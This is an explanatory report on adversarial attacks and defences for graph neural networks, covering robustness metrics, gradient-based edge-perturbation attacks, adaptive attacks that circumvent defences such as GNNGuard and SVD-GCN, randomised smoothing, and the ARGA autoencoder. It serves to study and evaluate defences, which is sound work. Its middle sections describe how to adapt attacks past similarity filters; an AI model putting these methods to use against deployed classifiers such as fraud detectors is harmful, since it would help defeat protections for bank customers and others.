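# Adversarial regularisation of learned representations as a defence against perturbed inputs, and its tests in graph neural networks

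## Graph neural networks, embeddings and perturbed inputs

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of objects (nodes) connected by links (edges). The nodes might be scientific papers linked by citations, or bank customers linked by payments. A part of the GNN called the encoder computes a vector of numbers for each node, the node's embedding, from the node's own attributes and those of its neighbours. A simpler component then uses the embeddings to predict, for example, a paper's topic or a customer's credit risk.

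Small changes to the graph can make these predictions wrong. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, give the example of fraudsters who fake connections with several high-credit customers to get past a fraud-detection model. Researchers have proposed two quite different techniques to make embeddings more robust, and the term "adversarial regularisation" covers both. Prior matching trains the encoder against a second network until the embeddings, taken together, follow a probability distribution fixed in advance. Adversarial training trains the model on inputs or hidden vectors that have been altered, within a limit, to raise its error.

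### The graph and the GCN layer

A GNN takes a graph as two tables of numbers. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row per node and one column per attribute. In a citation graph, the attributes usually record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in each paper.

The standard simple GNN, and the usual undefended baseline in robustness tests, is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Each of its layers computes

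H′ = φ(D^(-1/2) (A + I) D^(-1/2) H W)

where the factors do the following.

- H holds the current vectors, one row per node. In the first layer H is just X.
- W is a matrix of weights, which training adjusts. Multiplying by W mixes each node's attributes into new ones. All nodes share the same W.
- A + I is the adjacency matrix with 1s on the diagonal (I is the identity matrix). Multiplying by it adds up each node's vector and those of its neighbours. Without I, a node's own features would drop out of the sum.
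- D is the degree matrix of A + I. It is zero off the diagonal, and its entry for a node is the number of neighbours plus one. The two D^(-1/2) factors scale the sums so that well-connected nodes do not end up with enormous vectors.
- φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

For a single node i, the same rule is h_i′ = φ(Σ_j h_j W / √(d_i d_j)), where j runs over i and its neighbours, and d_i and d_j are the diagonal entries of D for nodes i and j. A neighbour's influence therefore shrinks as its own degree or the degree of i grows, so a link to a node with few links counts for more than a link to a node with many.

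Kipf and Welling's classifier stacks two such layers and turns each node's final vector into class probabilities. Training lowers the prediction error on the few nodes that have labels. With two layers, a node's output depends on everything within two steps of it.

Using data from neighbouring nodes can greatly improve accuracy. On Cora, a small citation graph, Kipf and Welling report 81.5% accuracy for the GCN and 55.1% for the same network without the graph. But it also makes each node's prediction depend on other nodes' data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, an early study of attacks on such models, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) pointed out that pooling many nodes might make a model more robust by diluting a false entry, or less robust by spreading it to nodes that the attacker never touched.

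### One added edge

A toy case shows how small a perturbation can change a node's predicted class. Each node has a single feature, and the model has no W or φ and replaces the GCN weighting with a plain average over the node and its neighbours. (*Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) uses this averaging in its version of GraphSAGE, another common GNN, but keeps W and φ.) A positive average means class A and a negative one means class B.

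A node with feature 0.2 has two neighbours with features 1.0 and -0.4. The average of the three features is (0.2 + 1.0 - 0.4)/3 = 0.267, which puts the node in class A. If someone adds an edge to a node with feature -1.5, the average becomes (0.8 - 1.5)/4 = -0.175 and the class changes to B, although none of the original three features has changed.

Deleting the edge to the neighbour at 1.0 also works, because the average then becomes -0.1. An attacker who cannot change edges has to lower the sum of the three features by more than 0.8 to bring it below zero, for example by lowering the neighbour's 1.0 to 0.1.

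More generally, suppose a node and its neighbours total k nodes, and their features have a positive average m. Adding one edge flips the class only if the new neighbour's feature is below -km. That threshold is -0.8 in the toy case. For a node with 29 neighbours and the same average, it is -8, and the graph may have no node with a feature that low. The GCN's weighting complicates this a little. If the added edge brings the target to three neighbours, a new neighbour with no other links has weight 1/√(4·2), about 0.35, compared with 0.25 in a plain average. A hub with d = 100 would have a weight of only 0.05.

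Real graphs behave similarly. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, tested six published attack methods on a GCN trained on Cora, allowing one change per target node. The attacks made the GCN misclassify between 26% and 32% of the targets, all of which it had classified correctly beforehand. A naive method that picks edges from node degrees and features, without using gradients or a copy of the model, caused 13% to be misclassified. Each run targeted a hand-picked mix of 50 nodes (the highest and lowest in degree, the most and least confidently classified, and ten at random), so these rates do not carry over to Cora as a whole. The same benchmark describes high-degree nodes as typically more resistant, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

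### Tasks and datasets

Embeddings are used for three main tasks in this literature. In node classification, the model is given the classes of a few nodes and predicts the rest, and is scored by accuracy. In link prediction, the experimenter hides some edges and tests whether the embeddings can predict them. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Regularized Graph Autoencoder for Graph Embedding*, hide 5% of the edges for tuning and 10% for testing, and score each pair of nodes by the inner product of their embeddings. They report average precision and AUC, which is the probability that a true edge scores higher than a pair with no edge. In node clustering, an algorithm such as k-means groups the embeddings, and the experimenter compares the groups with the true classes, which are not used in training.

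Most work on attacks and defences concerns node classification, whereas Pan and colleagues tested their prior-matching method on link prediction and clustering. Their results are therefore hard to compare with those of other studies of attacks and defences, even on the same dataset.

And it often is the same. Four citation graphs carry most of the evidence:

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Average degree | Nodes with training labels |
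| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 4.0 | 5.2% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 | 2.8 | 3.6% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.3% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 | 13.7 | 54% |

The label shares for the first three datasets come from the standard split, which has 20 labelled papers per class. The average degrees are so low that a single false edge makes up a large part of a typical node's neighbourhood.

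The three small graphs have known defects. Hu, Fey and colleagues (2020), in *Open Graph Benchmark*, cite findings that 42% of the nodes in Cora and 62% of those in Citeseer leak information between features and labels, and that 5% of Citeseer's nodes are duplicates. They add that different GNNs score almost identically on such small graphs, so a gain of a point or so on Cora is weak evidence. They designed ogbn-arxiv to be harder. It covers computer-science preprints and splits them by date, with models trained on papers up to 2017 and tested on papers from 2019 onwards. A GCN reaches 71.7% accuracy on this split and 73.5% on a random split of the same proportions. The small graphs remain in use, including in Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark.

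### What an attacker may change, and when

Zügner and colleagues distinguish structure attacks, which change A, from feature attacks, which change X. This report calls the changes structure perturbations and feature perturbations. Which is realistic depends on the application. *Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) argues for studying feature perturbations with the graph held fixed, because social network users often have large or total control over their own data. Buying fake followers, however, is a structure perturbation. An attacker may also inject new nodes, which changes both matrices.

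An attacker can change a node's prediction without controlling that node. Zügner and colleagues call it a direct attack if the attacker changes the target node itself, and an influencer attack if the attacker changes only other nodes. Lowering the neighbour's feature in the toy case was an influencer attack.

Without some limit, an attacker could replace the graph wholesale. The limit is the budget, which Zügner and colleagues write as

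Σ_u Σ_i |X_ui - X′_ui| + Σ_(u<v) |A_uv - A′_uv| ≤ Δ

Here X′ and A′ are the matrices after the attack, and the condition u < v ensures that each undirected edge is counted once. If all features and edges are 0 or 1, the left side is the number of flips.

A global budget of this kind caps the total number of changes to the graph but does not limit where they fall. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that on Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, a global budget of 5% allows 798 edge changes, while the average node has 5.68 neighbours and most nodes have fewer than three. An attacker can therefore rewire many neighbourhoods completely. It is then doubtful whether the model's changed prediction is an error, since a paper whose citations have all been replaced may no longer belong to its old topic.

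Their remedy is to add a local budget that caps the number of edge changes at each node, usually at half the node's degree, rounded down. The toy attack would just fit within this cap, since the target has two neighbours and may gain or lose one edge, provided the node at the other end of the new edge also has room in its budget. An attacker could not change any edges of a node with a single neighbour. Robust accuracy under a 5% global budget can differ from robust accuracy under the same budget with local caps, so a paper that reports only one may make its defence look much better or worse than it is.

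Attacks also differ in timing. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a model that has already been trained on the clean graph and stays fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the model trains on it. Poisoning is usually harder to compute because the attacker has to anticipate how the changes will affect training. In Ngo and colleagues' experiment on Cora, a GCN retrained on each altered graph misclassified 29% to 33% of the targets across the same six methods, slightly more than under evasion.

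In the transductive setting, the training graph includes the nodes to be classified, with their features and edges but without their labels. Kipf and Welling tested the GCN this way. In the inductive setting, the model receives those nodes only at test time. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017) introduced GraphSAGE for this setting, though a GCN can also work inductively.

Zügner and colleagues considered evasion attacks unrealistic in the transductive setting because the model trains on the same nodes it will classify, so anyone who tampers with those nodes also poisons the training data. Many later papers nevertheless tested evasion transductively. Gosch and colleagues object that a model can look robust in such tests by memorising the clean graph, which an inductive test prevents.

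### "Adversarial" and "robust"

Adversarial training includes an adversary who changes the inputs in the optimisation itself. Gosch and colleagues write it as a min-max problem, in which the model's weights are chosen to minimise the highest loss on the labelled nodes that any altered graph within the attack budget can cause.

The other meaning of "adversarial" comes from generative adversarial networks. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes these as a game in which a generator learns to imitate data while a discriminator learns to tell the imitations from real samples. In prior matching, the encoder takes the generator's place, and samples from the fixed distribution replace the real data. This too is a min-max problem, but the inner maximisation is over the discriminator's weights, and the graph stays unchanged. Any protection against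 altered inputs would be a side effect, because the objective does not include them. The terminology can obscure this, since Pan and colleagues call their method an "adversarial training scheme", which in the literature on attacks would mean training on perturbed graphs.

"Robust" is worse, with at least three meanings in circulation.

Robustness can mean good performance on real data, which are already sparse and noisy. Pan and colleagues use the word this way. They argue that unregularised embeddings can be poor on such data, and they test link prediction, clustering and visualisation on the ordinary citation graphs. The closest they come to perturbing the inputs is hiding some edges for link prediction, so that there are edges to predict.

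A second meaning is stability under random change, such as edges missing by chance or noise in the features. The third is stability under the worst change that the budget allows. These two can differ widely. Suppose that one in twenty nodes in the graph around the toy example has a feature below -0.8. A random new edge then flips the target's class about 5% of the time, so the target would score 95% stable in a test with random noise, even though an attacker who can pick the edge flips the class every time.

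If no change within the budget can alter a prediction, then no random change within the same budget can either, but stability under random changes does not guarantee stability under adversarial ones. Neither kind of stability implies that the predictions are accurate, since a model that puts every node in class A is perfectly stable in both senses.

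## How robustness is measured

Robust accuracy is the accuracy that remains after the most damaging change the budget allows. Let Φ be the set of altered graphs within the budget, T the set of test nodes, y_v the true class of node v and f_v(G′) the model's prediction for v on the altered graph G′. For an attacker who wants to damage the whole test set with one altered graph, robust accuracy is

R_joint = min_(G′ in Φ) (1/|T|) Σ_v 1[f_v(G′) = y_v]

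where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An attacker who goes after single nodes can use a different graph for each, so the minimum moves inside the sum:

R_single = (1/|T|) Σ_v min_(G′ in Φ) 1[f_v(G′) = y_v]

For the same Φ, R_single is never higher than R_joint, because the attacker in R_single could always reuse the graph that does the most damage overall. For a poisoning attack, f is the model retrained on G′.

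Testing every permitted graph is infeasible except for tiny budgets. Cora's 2,708 nodes form 3.67 million pairs, and an attacker can flip any pair by adding or deleting an edge. Two flips can produce 6.7 trillion different graphs. With a budget of 5% of the edges, the number of possible graphs has more than 1,200 digits.

Researchers therefore bound robust accuracy from both sides. If an attack produces a permitted graph on which the model scores 60%, robust accuracy is at most 60%. A better search can lower that figure but never raise it. From the other side, a certificate is a proof that no permitted change alters the prediction for a given node. Certified accuracy is the share of nodes that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists, so robust accuracy is at least that high:

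certified accuracy ≤ R_single ≤ R_joint ≤ accuracy under any joint attack

This makes it hard to compare two models by attacking them. Suppose a GCN keeps 60% accuracy under attack and a defended model keeps 70%. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the defended model's true value could still be 40% if the attack's search was poorly suited to it. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, argue that the bound is probably tighter for a GCN because several groups have built attacks specifically for GCNs, which would bias the comparison in favour of the defences.

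### Searching for damaging changes

Most attacks treat each edge as any number between 0 and 1, so the model's loss has a gradient with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix. An absent edge with a large positive gradient is a candidate for addition, and an existing edge with a large negative gradient is a candidate for deletion. The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA), in the version that Mujkanovic and colleagues use against a whole test set, computes these gradients once and flips the highest-ranked edges until it exhausts the budget.

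A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an edge, but the attacker has to flip the edge completely. The toy node from the previous section averages the features 0.2, 1.0 and -0.4. If the edge to the neighbour at 1.0 has weight w, the average is (w - 0.2)/(w + 2). At w = 1 the average is 0.267 and its slope is 0.244, so a straight-line estimate gives 0.022 when the edge is removed (w = 0), which would leave the node in class A. The true value at w = 0 is -0.1, which is class B, so a single gradient step wrongly predicts that the attack fails.

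Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. It works on a matrix P that holds a flip probability for every pair of nodes.

1. Compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to P and move P a short way in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Clip every entry to the range from 0 to 1.
3. If the entries, counted once per pair, add up to more than the budget Δ, replace P with the nearest matrix that satisfies the budget.
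4. After the last round, sample whole graphs by flipping each pair with its probability in P, and keep the most damaging sample that respects the budget.

Step 3 enforces the budget only on average. Four entries of 0.5 use up a budget of two, but sampling them can produce anything from zero to four flips, so step 4 has to discard some samples. Mujkanovic and colleagues run 200 rounds against a GCN and draw 100 samples. The method also has a weakness they call the relaxation gap, which is that the loss on a graph with fractional edges need not match the loss on any graph with whole edges.

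Measured robustness also depends on the loss the attacker maximises. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so an attacker who maximises it over the whole test set can waste edge changes on nodes that the model already misclassifies. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead use losses based on the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. One variant passes the margin through a function that flattens out at both ends, so that pushing a misclassified node further barely changes the loss.

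For poisoning, the attacker either reuses a graph found by an evasion attack or differentiates through the training run, so that the gradient includes an edge's effect on the learned weights. Metattack takes the second approach and flips one edge at a time. Mujkanovic and colleagues combined the same gradient with the PGD procedure to create Meta-PGD, which can undo early choices.

On larger graphs P becomes too big. The 169,343 nodes of ogbn-arxiv form 14.3 billion pairs. FGA also needs the full matrix, and Ngo and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried it on ogbn-arxiv because it required over 100 GiB. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) proposed projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD) in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*. It follows the PGD procedure but uses only a random block of b pairs in each round, then keeps the pairs with high flip probabilities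 and replaces the others with new random ones. Memory use therefore grows with b rather than with the square of the number of nodes. According to *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023), Geisler and colleagues ran PR-BCD on graphs of up to 100 million nodes. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) uses the same block sampling for poisoning.

Searching in blocks can leave most node pairs untested. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked ogbn-arxiv with blocks of one million pairs and 200 rounds of resampling, which could cover at most 1.4% of all pairs. Geisler and colleagues argue that an effective attack does not have to test every edge, and on small graphs they found that PR-BCD did about as well as the full search over a wide range of block sizes. Block size affected the result more on larger graphs, so accuracy under PR-BCD may be a looser upper bound there.

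### Randomised smoothing and certified accuracy

Randomised smoothing produces certificates without analysing the network's internals. Its simplest version for graphs makes many noisy copies of the graph, deleting each edge independently with probability q, and runs a trained classifier f on each copy. The smoothed classifier g gives a node the class that f outputs most often across the copies. The share of copies in which f puts the node in class A is p.

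If an attacker adds one edge, the noise deletes it in a share q of the copies of the attacked graph. Those copies follow the same distribution as copies of the clean graph, so f outputs A in a share p of them. In the remaining copies, f might never output A. Class A therefore keeps at least a share qp of the votes, and at least q^r·p after r added edges. As long as this bound exceeds 1/2, A keeps its majority, so the prediction of g cannot change.

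A similar argument applies to deleted edges. A share q^r of the clean copies lack the r deleted edges and look exactly like copies of the attacked graph. In the worst case, all votes against A come from this share. Class A then keeps at least 1 - (1 - p)/q^r of the votes.

With q = 0.8 and p = 0.9, the bound for added edges is 0.72 after one, 0.58 after two and 0.46 after three. The bound must stay above 1/2, so the certificate covers two added edges. For deletions, it stays above 1/2 up to seven edges. In practice, p is estimated from a finite number of copies, so the calculation has to use a cautious value. If the model predicts A for 900 of 1,000 copies, the lower 99% confidence bound on p is about 0.88, which still certifies two additions.

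Other versions of the method also add random edges, but they must add few, because adding even 1% of Cora's absent edges would put about 36,600 new edges in a graph that has 5,429.

A certified accuracy of 55% for two added edges, for example, means that g classifies 55% of the test nodes correctly and that, at the stated confidence level, adding any two edges to the graph cannot change those predictions. The other 45% include nodes that g gets wrong without any attack, and nodes for which the bound was too weak to rule out an attack, whether or not one exists. The guarantee applies only to g, not to f used by itself without the noisy copies and the vote.

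More noise lets the certificate cover more changes but leaves less of the graph to learn from, so certified accuracy should be reported alongside the clean accuracy of g. Mujkanovic and colleagues' version of Cora-ML has 5,069 edges, so a 5% budget allows 253 changes. To certify 253 additions with the deletion scheme, q would have to exceed 0.997 even if the classifier predicted the right class on every copy, and on average only about 14 edges would remain in each copy. Certificates of this kind are useful for changes to a handful of edges, but joint attacks often change hundreds. Ngo and colleagues left certified accuracy out of their benchmark because most of the defences they tested had no compatible implementation.

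### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Without a certificate, evidence of a model's robustness depends on how thoroughly the model has been attacked. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that published defences had mostly been tested with attacks designed for other models. Evaluators usually computed a perturbed graph against an undefended GCN, or a simplified version of one, and then fed it to the defended model. An adaptive attack instead uses full knowledge of the defended model, including its parameters and every defensive component.

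They classified 49 published defences by whether each improves the graph, the training or the architecture. Before running any experiments, they picked seven, usually choosing the most cited defence in a category. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, and ProGNN learns a cleaned graph along with the model. GRAND trains on randomly altered copies of the features and penalises disagreement between the resulting predictions. GNNGuard gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, Soft-Median-GDC replaces the neighbourhood average with a softened median, and RGCN represents hidden vectors as Gaussian distributions.

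The tests covered evasion and poisoning on Cora-ML and Citeseer, with five random splits (10% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing). Joint attacks could change up to 15% of all edges. For attacks on single nodes, the researchers drew 120 targets per split in six degree groups, from one neighbour to 15 to 25 neighbours, and allowed changes of up to 200% of the target's degree. At each budget they kept the result of the strongest attack. They also tuned the hyperparameters of all the defences and the GCN to improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy. Many defences had done poorly with their published settings.

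Each model's score was the area under its curve of accuracy against attack budget, so the result did not depend on a single budget. For joint attacks, only the area above the accuracy of a plain neural network that ignores the edges counted, because a user would do better with the plain network once a GNN's accuracy falls below that level. This score runs from 0% for the plain network to 100% for perfect accuracy.

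Adaptive attacks lowered these area scores by an average of 40% in relative terms, compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about level with it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than reported in their papers. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% after a joint attack changed 2% of the edges, or about 100 edges.

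Mujkanovic and colleagues' attack on SVD-GCN shows how an attack can be adapted to a defence. SVD-GCN uses a low-rank approximation of the graph, which filters out most of the edges that attacks on a GCN add and has unstable gradients. While searching for edges to add, they replaced the approximation with a simple formula that estimates how much of each new edge would get through the filter. The attack then favoured edges between high-degree nodes, which the filter preserves. They tested the resulting graph on the unmodified defence. Developing a first working version of this attack took about three days, compared with about half an hour for the attack on Jaccard-GCN.

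On ogbn-arxiv with PR-BCD, a variant of Jaccard-GCN for continuous features partly resisted the transferred attack but did slightly worse than a GCN under the adaptive attack. The researchers did not find a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. On Cora-ML, models with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust.

They left adversarial training out of the study, for three reasons:

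- It needs the clean graph, which a poisoned model never sees. Training against changes to an already poisoned graph might even reinforce the attack.
- An adaptive poisoning attack on it is very expensive, because the attacker has to differentiate through a training run that itself contains many attacks.
- They considered adversarial training against edge changes an unsolved problem that needed its own paper, since the reported gains had come from additional tricks such as self-training (training a second model on labels guessed by a first).

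The first two reasons concern poisoning. They don't rule out an adaptive evaluation in an evasion test, where the clean graph is available for training. Ngo and colleagues also exclude adversarial training, again because it requires the clean graph, so neither study tests it.

### GNNGuard in two evaluations

Ngo and colleagues' benchmark is broader than Mujkanovic and colleagues' study but addresses a different question. It used over 453,000 training runs, more than three quarters of them to choose hyperparameters. It applies seven attacks to four undefended and nine defended models, using six datasets, five random splits and three runs per split. The targets are the mix of 50 nodes described in the previous section, 20 of which are chosen by degree. The earlier Graph Robustness Benchmark of 2021 also relied on transferred attacks.

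With one changed edge on Cora, the percentages of targets misclassified were as follows.

| Attack | GCN, evasion | GNNGuard, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive (degrees and features only) | 13.20 | 6.27 | 15.47 | 6.93 |
| FGA | 27.87 | 6.67 | 30.00 | 7.47 |
| Nettack (greedy, simplified GCN) | 29.60 | 6.80 | 33.47 | 7.47 |
| PGD | 29.33 | 6.80 | 31.73 | 6.93 |
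| PR-BCD | 32.13 | 8.13 | 32.80 | 8.93 |
| SGA (searches near the target) | 26.27 | 8.40 | 29.33 | 9.60 |
| GOttack (selects by graph pattern) | 28.53 | 8.40 | 33.33 | 10.27 |

GNNGuard looks very robust in these tests. The strongest evasion attack causes the GCN to misclassify 32.13% of its targets, while no evasion attack causes GNNGuard to misclassify more than 8.40%. With five changed edges, GNNGuard's average misclassification rate over the seven attacks and the three citation graphs is 17.61%. In Mujkanovic and colleagues' study, however, GNNGuard is not among the defences that kept an advantage over a GCN under adaptive attack.

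The two results are compatible. GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity of the two nodes at each edge and drops the edge if the similarity is below 0.1. Attacks computed on an undefended GCN tend to connect dissimilar nodes, and GNNGuard removes those connections. This would explain why, in the table, PR-BCD leads the naive attack by 19 points against the GCN but by only two against GNNGuard. The two-point lead is smaller than the standard deviations, which are about three to five points.

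Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted their attack to the similarity filter. A standard gradient search gets no gradient for edges that the filter would drop, so they moved the filtering step to a point in the calculation where it no longer blocked the gradient, and adjusted a constant to keep the calculation numerically stable. The resulting attacks connected nodes with very similar features and relied more on deleting edges, which the filter cannot restore.

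Ngo and colleagues state that attacks crafted to circumvent a defence's core mechanism are outside their scope. They assume that neither side knows the other's model, which they consider more realistic. They also ran PR-BCD directly against defended models and found only marginal differences from the transferred version, but this result is inconclusive because a direct gradient search can fail for the reason just described. The results for GRAND also raise doubts. The naive attack did the most damage to this defence in 26 of 30 settings, ahead of all the gradient-based attacks, which would be surprising if those attacks came close to the worst case.

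The 8.40% is therefore an estimate of how well GNNGuard performs against attackers who do not know it is in use. It gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the adaptive study suggests that this bound is loose.

Finding the worst single-edge change doesn't require gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues' brute-force attack tries every possible edge at the target or one of its neighbours, which on Cora is about 13,500 candidates for a node with four neighbours. For a two-layer model under evasion, it finds the true worst case, apart from small effects that more distant edges have through the degree scaling. Running it on the same 50 targets would show how much of GNNGuard's advantage is real at a budget of one edge. For larger budgets, the attack chooses edges one at a time and may miss the worst case, although it was still often the strongest attack on single nodes in their tests.

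### The choice of targets and models

Both studies show that the result depends on which nodes the attacker targets. Researchers usually select ten nodes with high margins, ten with low margins and twenty at random, without considering degree. Ngo and colleagues found that including degree as a criterion lowered misclassification rates by 9.8% on average, and by about 15% on PubMed. On Cora, the misclassification rate averaged over three leading attacks and four undefended models was 88% for nodes with one neighbour and 6% for nodes with 14. In their tests with altered features, the rates were 95% for low-degree nodes and 12% for high-degree nodes.

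The attack budget explains much of the apparent robustness of high-degree nodes. Ngo and colleagues allow the same one to five changes for every target, which can replace the whole neighbourhood of a node with one neighbour but barely alters that of a hub. Mujkanovic and colleagues scale the budget with degree, and the success rate then hardly depended on degree. Five changes at a node with five neighbours worked about as often as one change at a node with one. High-degree nodes are therefore more robust than low-degree nodes when the number of changes is fixed, but not when it is proportional to degree.

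Measured robustness also depends on how hyperparameters are chosen. Many attack papers test a model with fixed hyperparameters, whereas Ngo and colleagues choose them separately for each split by validation accuracy on clean data. This changed the misclassification rate by 5.2% on average, with extremes of -16.4% and +19.1%. On GraphSAGE and GIN, another common GNN, the naive attack's misclassification rate fell by 9.15% on average, and the attack dropped 2.74 places in the ranking of seven attacks. The tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but sometimes harder to attack on PubMed.

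Rankings of attacks also depend on the graph and on the model used to compute the attack. PR-BCD, computed on a GCN, was the strongest evasion attack against GCNs on Cora at every budget from one to five edges, but Nettack usually beat it when the victim was a different kind of GNN. Nettack had the best average rank on the citation graphs, where linked nodes mostly share a class, but the second worst on two Wikipedia graphs where linked nodes often differ in class. On Squirrel, one of these Wikipedia graphs, the GCN misclassified 1.87% of target nodes when Nettack changed one edge, compared with 69.87% when PR-BCD did.

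On Chameleon, the other Wikipedia graph, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was zero under every attack and budget because its filter had deleted every edge in the graph, so changes to the edges could not affect its predictions. The benchmark's score does not measure the resulting loss of accuracy, because it counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy would include that loss because it counts every test node.

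### Expected robustness

The worst case is hard to compute, so some researchers measure an average instead. Expected robustness measures how likely the model's output is to move by more than a set tolerance when the input changes at random within the budget. Sampling is enough to estimate this, with no need for a search for the worst change, which might be too weak to find it. If 5% of random changes flip a prediction, 10,000 samples will typically give the rate to within half a percentage point. The drawback, as the toy node showed, is that an attacker does not choose changes at random.

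Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, links the expected robustness of a GNN to how close its weight matrices are to orthonormal. He proposes GCORN, a GCN variant that enforces this property during training to resist feature attacks. This can help because multiplying by a matrix with orthonormal rows or columns never lengthens a vector, and neither the degree-scaled adjacency matrix nor ReLU increases the overall size of a perturbation. A change to the features therefore cannot grow as it passes through the layers, but it can still be large enough to change the predicted class of a node with a small margin.

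This argument holds only if the adjacency matrix stays fixed, so it offers no protection against changed edges. Ngo and colleagues' figures for such changes are consistent with this. With one changed edge on Cora, the average misclassification rate over the seven evasion attacks is 22.3% for GCORN and 26.7% for the plain GCN.

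## Matching embeddings to a fixed distribution

An autoencoder pairs an encoder with a decoder, which tries to reconstruct the input from the embedding. Training reduces only the reconstruction error, so the encoder can put embeddings anywhere as long as the decoder can still use them. Large regions of the embedding space may correspond to no input, and nearly identical images can end up far apart, which *Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2015) describes as a "fracture" of the data. Pan and colleagues similarly argue that an unregularised graph encoder often learns little more than a copy of its input.

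### The adversarial autoencoder

Makhzani and colleagues' remedy is to require the embeddings, taken together, to follow a prior p(z) chosen in advance. "Taken together" has an exact meaning. If p_d is the distribution of the data and q(z|x) is the distribution of embeddings that the encoder produces for an input x, the pooled distribution is

q(z) = ∫ q(z|x) p_d(x) dx

If the encoder is deterministic, meaning it gives each input a single embedding, q(z) is the distribution of embeddings of randomly chosen inputs. Training alternates between two phases on each batch of data.

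1. In the reconstruction phase, the encoder and decoder are adjusted together to lower the reconstruction error.
2. In the regularisation phase, the discriminator first learns to separate samples of p(z) from embeddings. The encoder's weights then move in the direction that makes the discriminator mistake embeddings for samples of p(z).

The discriminator needs samples from the prior but no formula for it, so Makhzani and colleagues could use a spiral "swiss roll" as the prior for images of handwritten digits.

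Their main aim was to generate data. Once the embeddings fill the prior, decoding a random point from it gives a plausible image. With a two-dimensional Gaussian prior, the embeddings of held-out digits left no visible holes. Regularisation also helped classification. With all the training labels, their model had an error rate of 0.85%, compared with 1.25% for a network of the same architecture trained with dropout, a standard regulariser that switches off random units. The tests used ordinary images, and resistance to altered inputs was not a goal.

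The idea that matched embeddings fill the space applies less easily to graphs. Pan and colleagues use 16-dimensional embeddings, and the signs of the 16 coordinates divide the space into 65,536 regions, so Cora's 2,708 nodes must leave at least 95% of them empty. This emptiness alone does not help the discriminator distinguish the embeddings from Gaussian samples, since 2,708 samples from a true Gaussian would also leave most of the regions empty.

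### ARGA step by step

The adversarially regularised graph autoencoder (ARGA) applies the method to graphs. Its encoder is a two-layer GCN without a nonlinearity at the end:

Z = S ReLU(S X W_0) W_1, where S = D^(-1/2) (A + I) D^(-1/2)

Row i of Z is the embedding z_i. The first layer has 32 units and the second has 16. The decoder has no weights of its own. It gives each pair of nodes an edge probability of

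p_ij = sigmoid(z_i·z_j) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z_i·z_j))

In two dimensions, nodes at (1, 2) and (2, 0.5) have an inner product of 3, so the decoder gives them an edge probability of 0.95. A node at (-1, 0) has an inner product of -1 with the first node, so their edge probability is 0.27. Perpendicular embeddings give exactly 0.5. The decoder reconstructs only the edges, and the node features affect the reconstruction only through the encoder.

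The reconstruction loss is the usual one for yes-or-no predictions:

L_rec = -Σ_ij [A_ij log p_ij + (1 - A_ij) log(1 - p_ij)]

The discriminator D is a small network with hidden layers of 16 and 64 units. It takes one embedding and outputs the probability that the vector came from the prior. Its loss is

L_D = -½ E_a[log D(a)] - ½ E_z[log(1 - D(z))]

where a is a sample of the prior and z is a node's embedding. If the two distributions are identical, the best the discriminator can do is to output 1/2 every time, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. A lower loss means that it has found some difference.

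Each training iteration goes as follows.

1. Compute Z for the whole graph.
2. Draw m embeddings from Z and m samples from the prior, and update the discriminator to lower L_D. Repeat this K times.
3. Update the encoder.

Step 3 of the printed algorithm updates the autoencoder with the reconstruction loss alone (plus a further term, described below, in the variational version). Followed literally, the algorithm would train a discriminator that had no effect on the embeddings, and ARGA would be an ordinary graph autoencoder. In the accompanying text, however, this step also trains the encoder to confuse the discriminator, and in the paper's min-max objective the encoder minimises E_z[log(1 - D(z))]. The intended method must therefore include this second loss. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2019) print the same algorithm in *Learning Graph Embedding with Adversarial Training Methods*, an extended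 version of the work.

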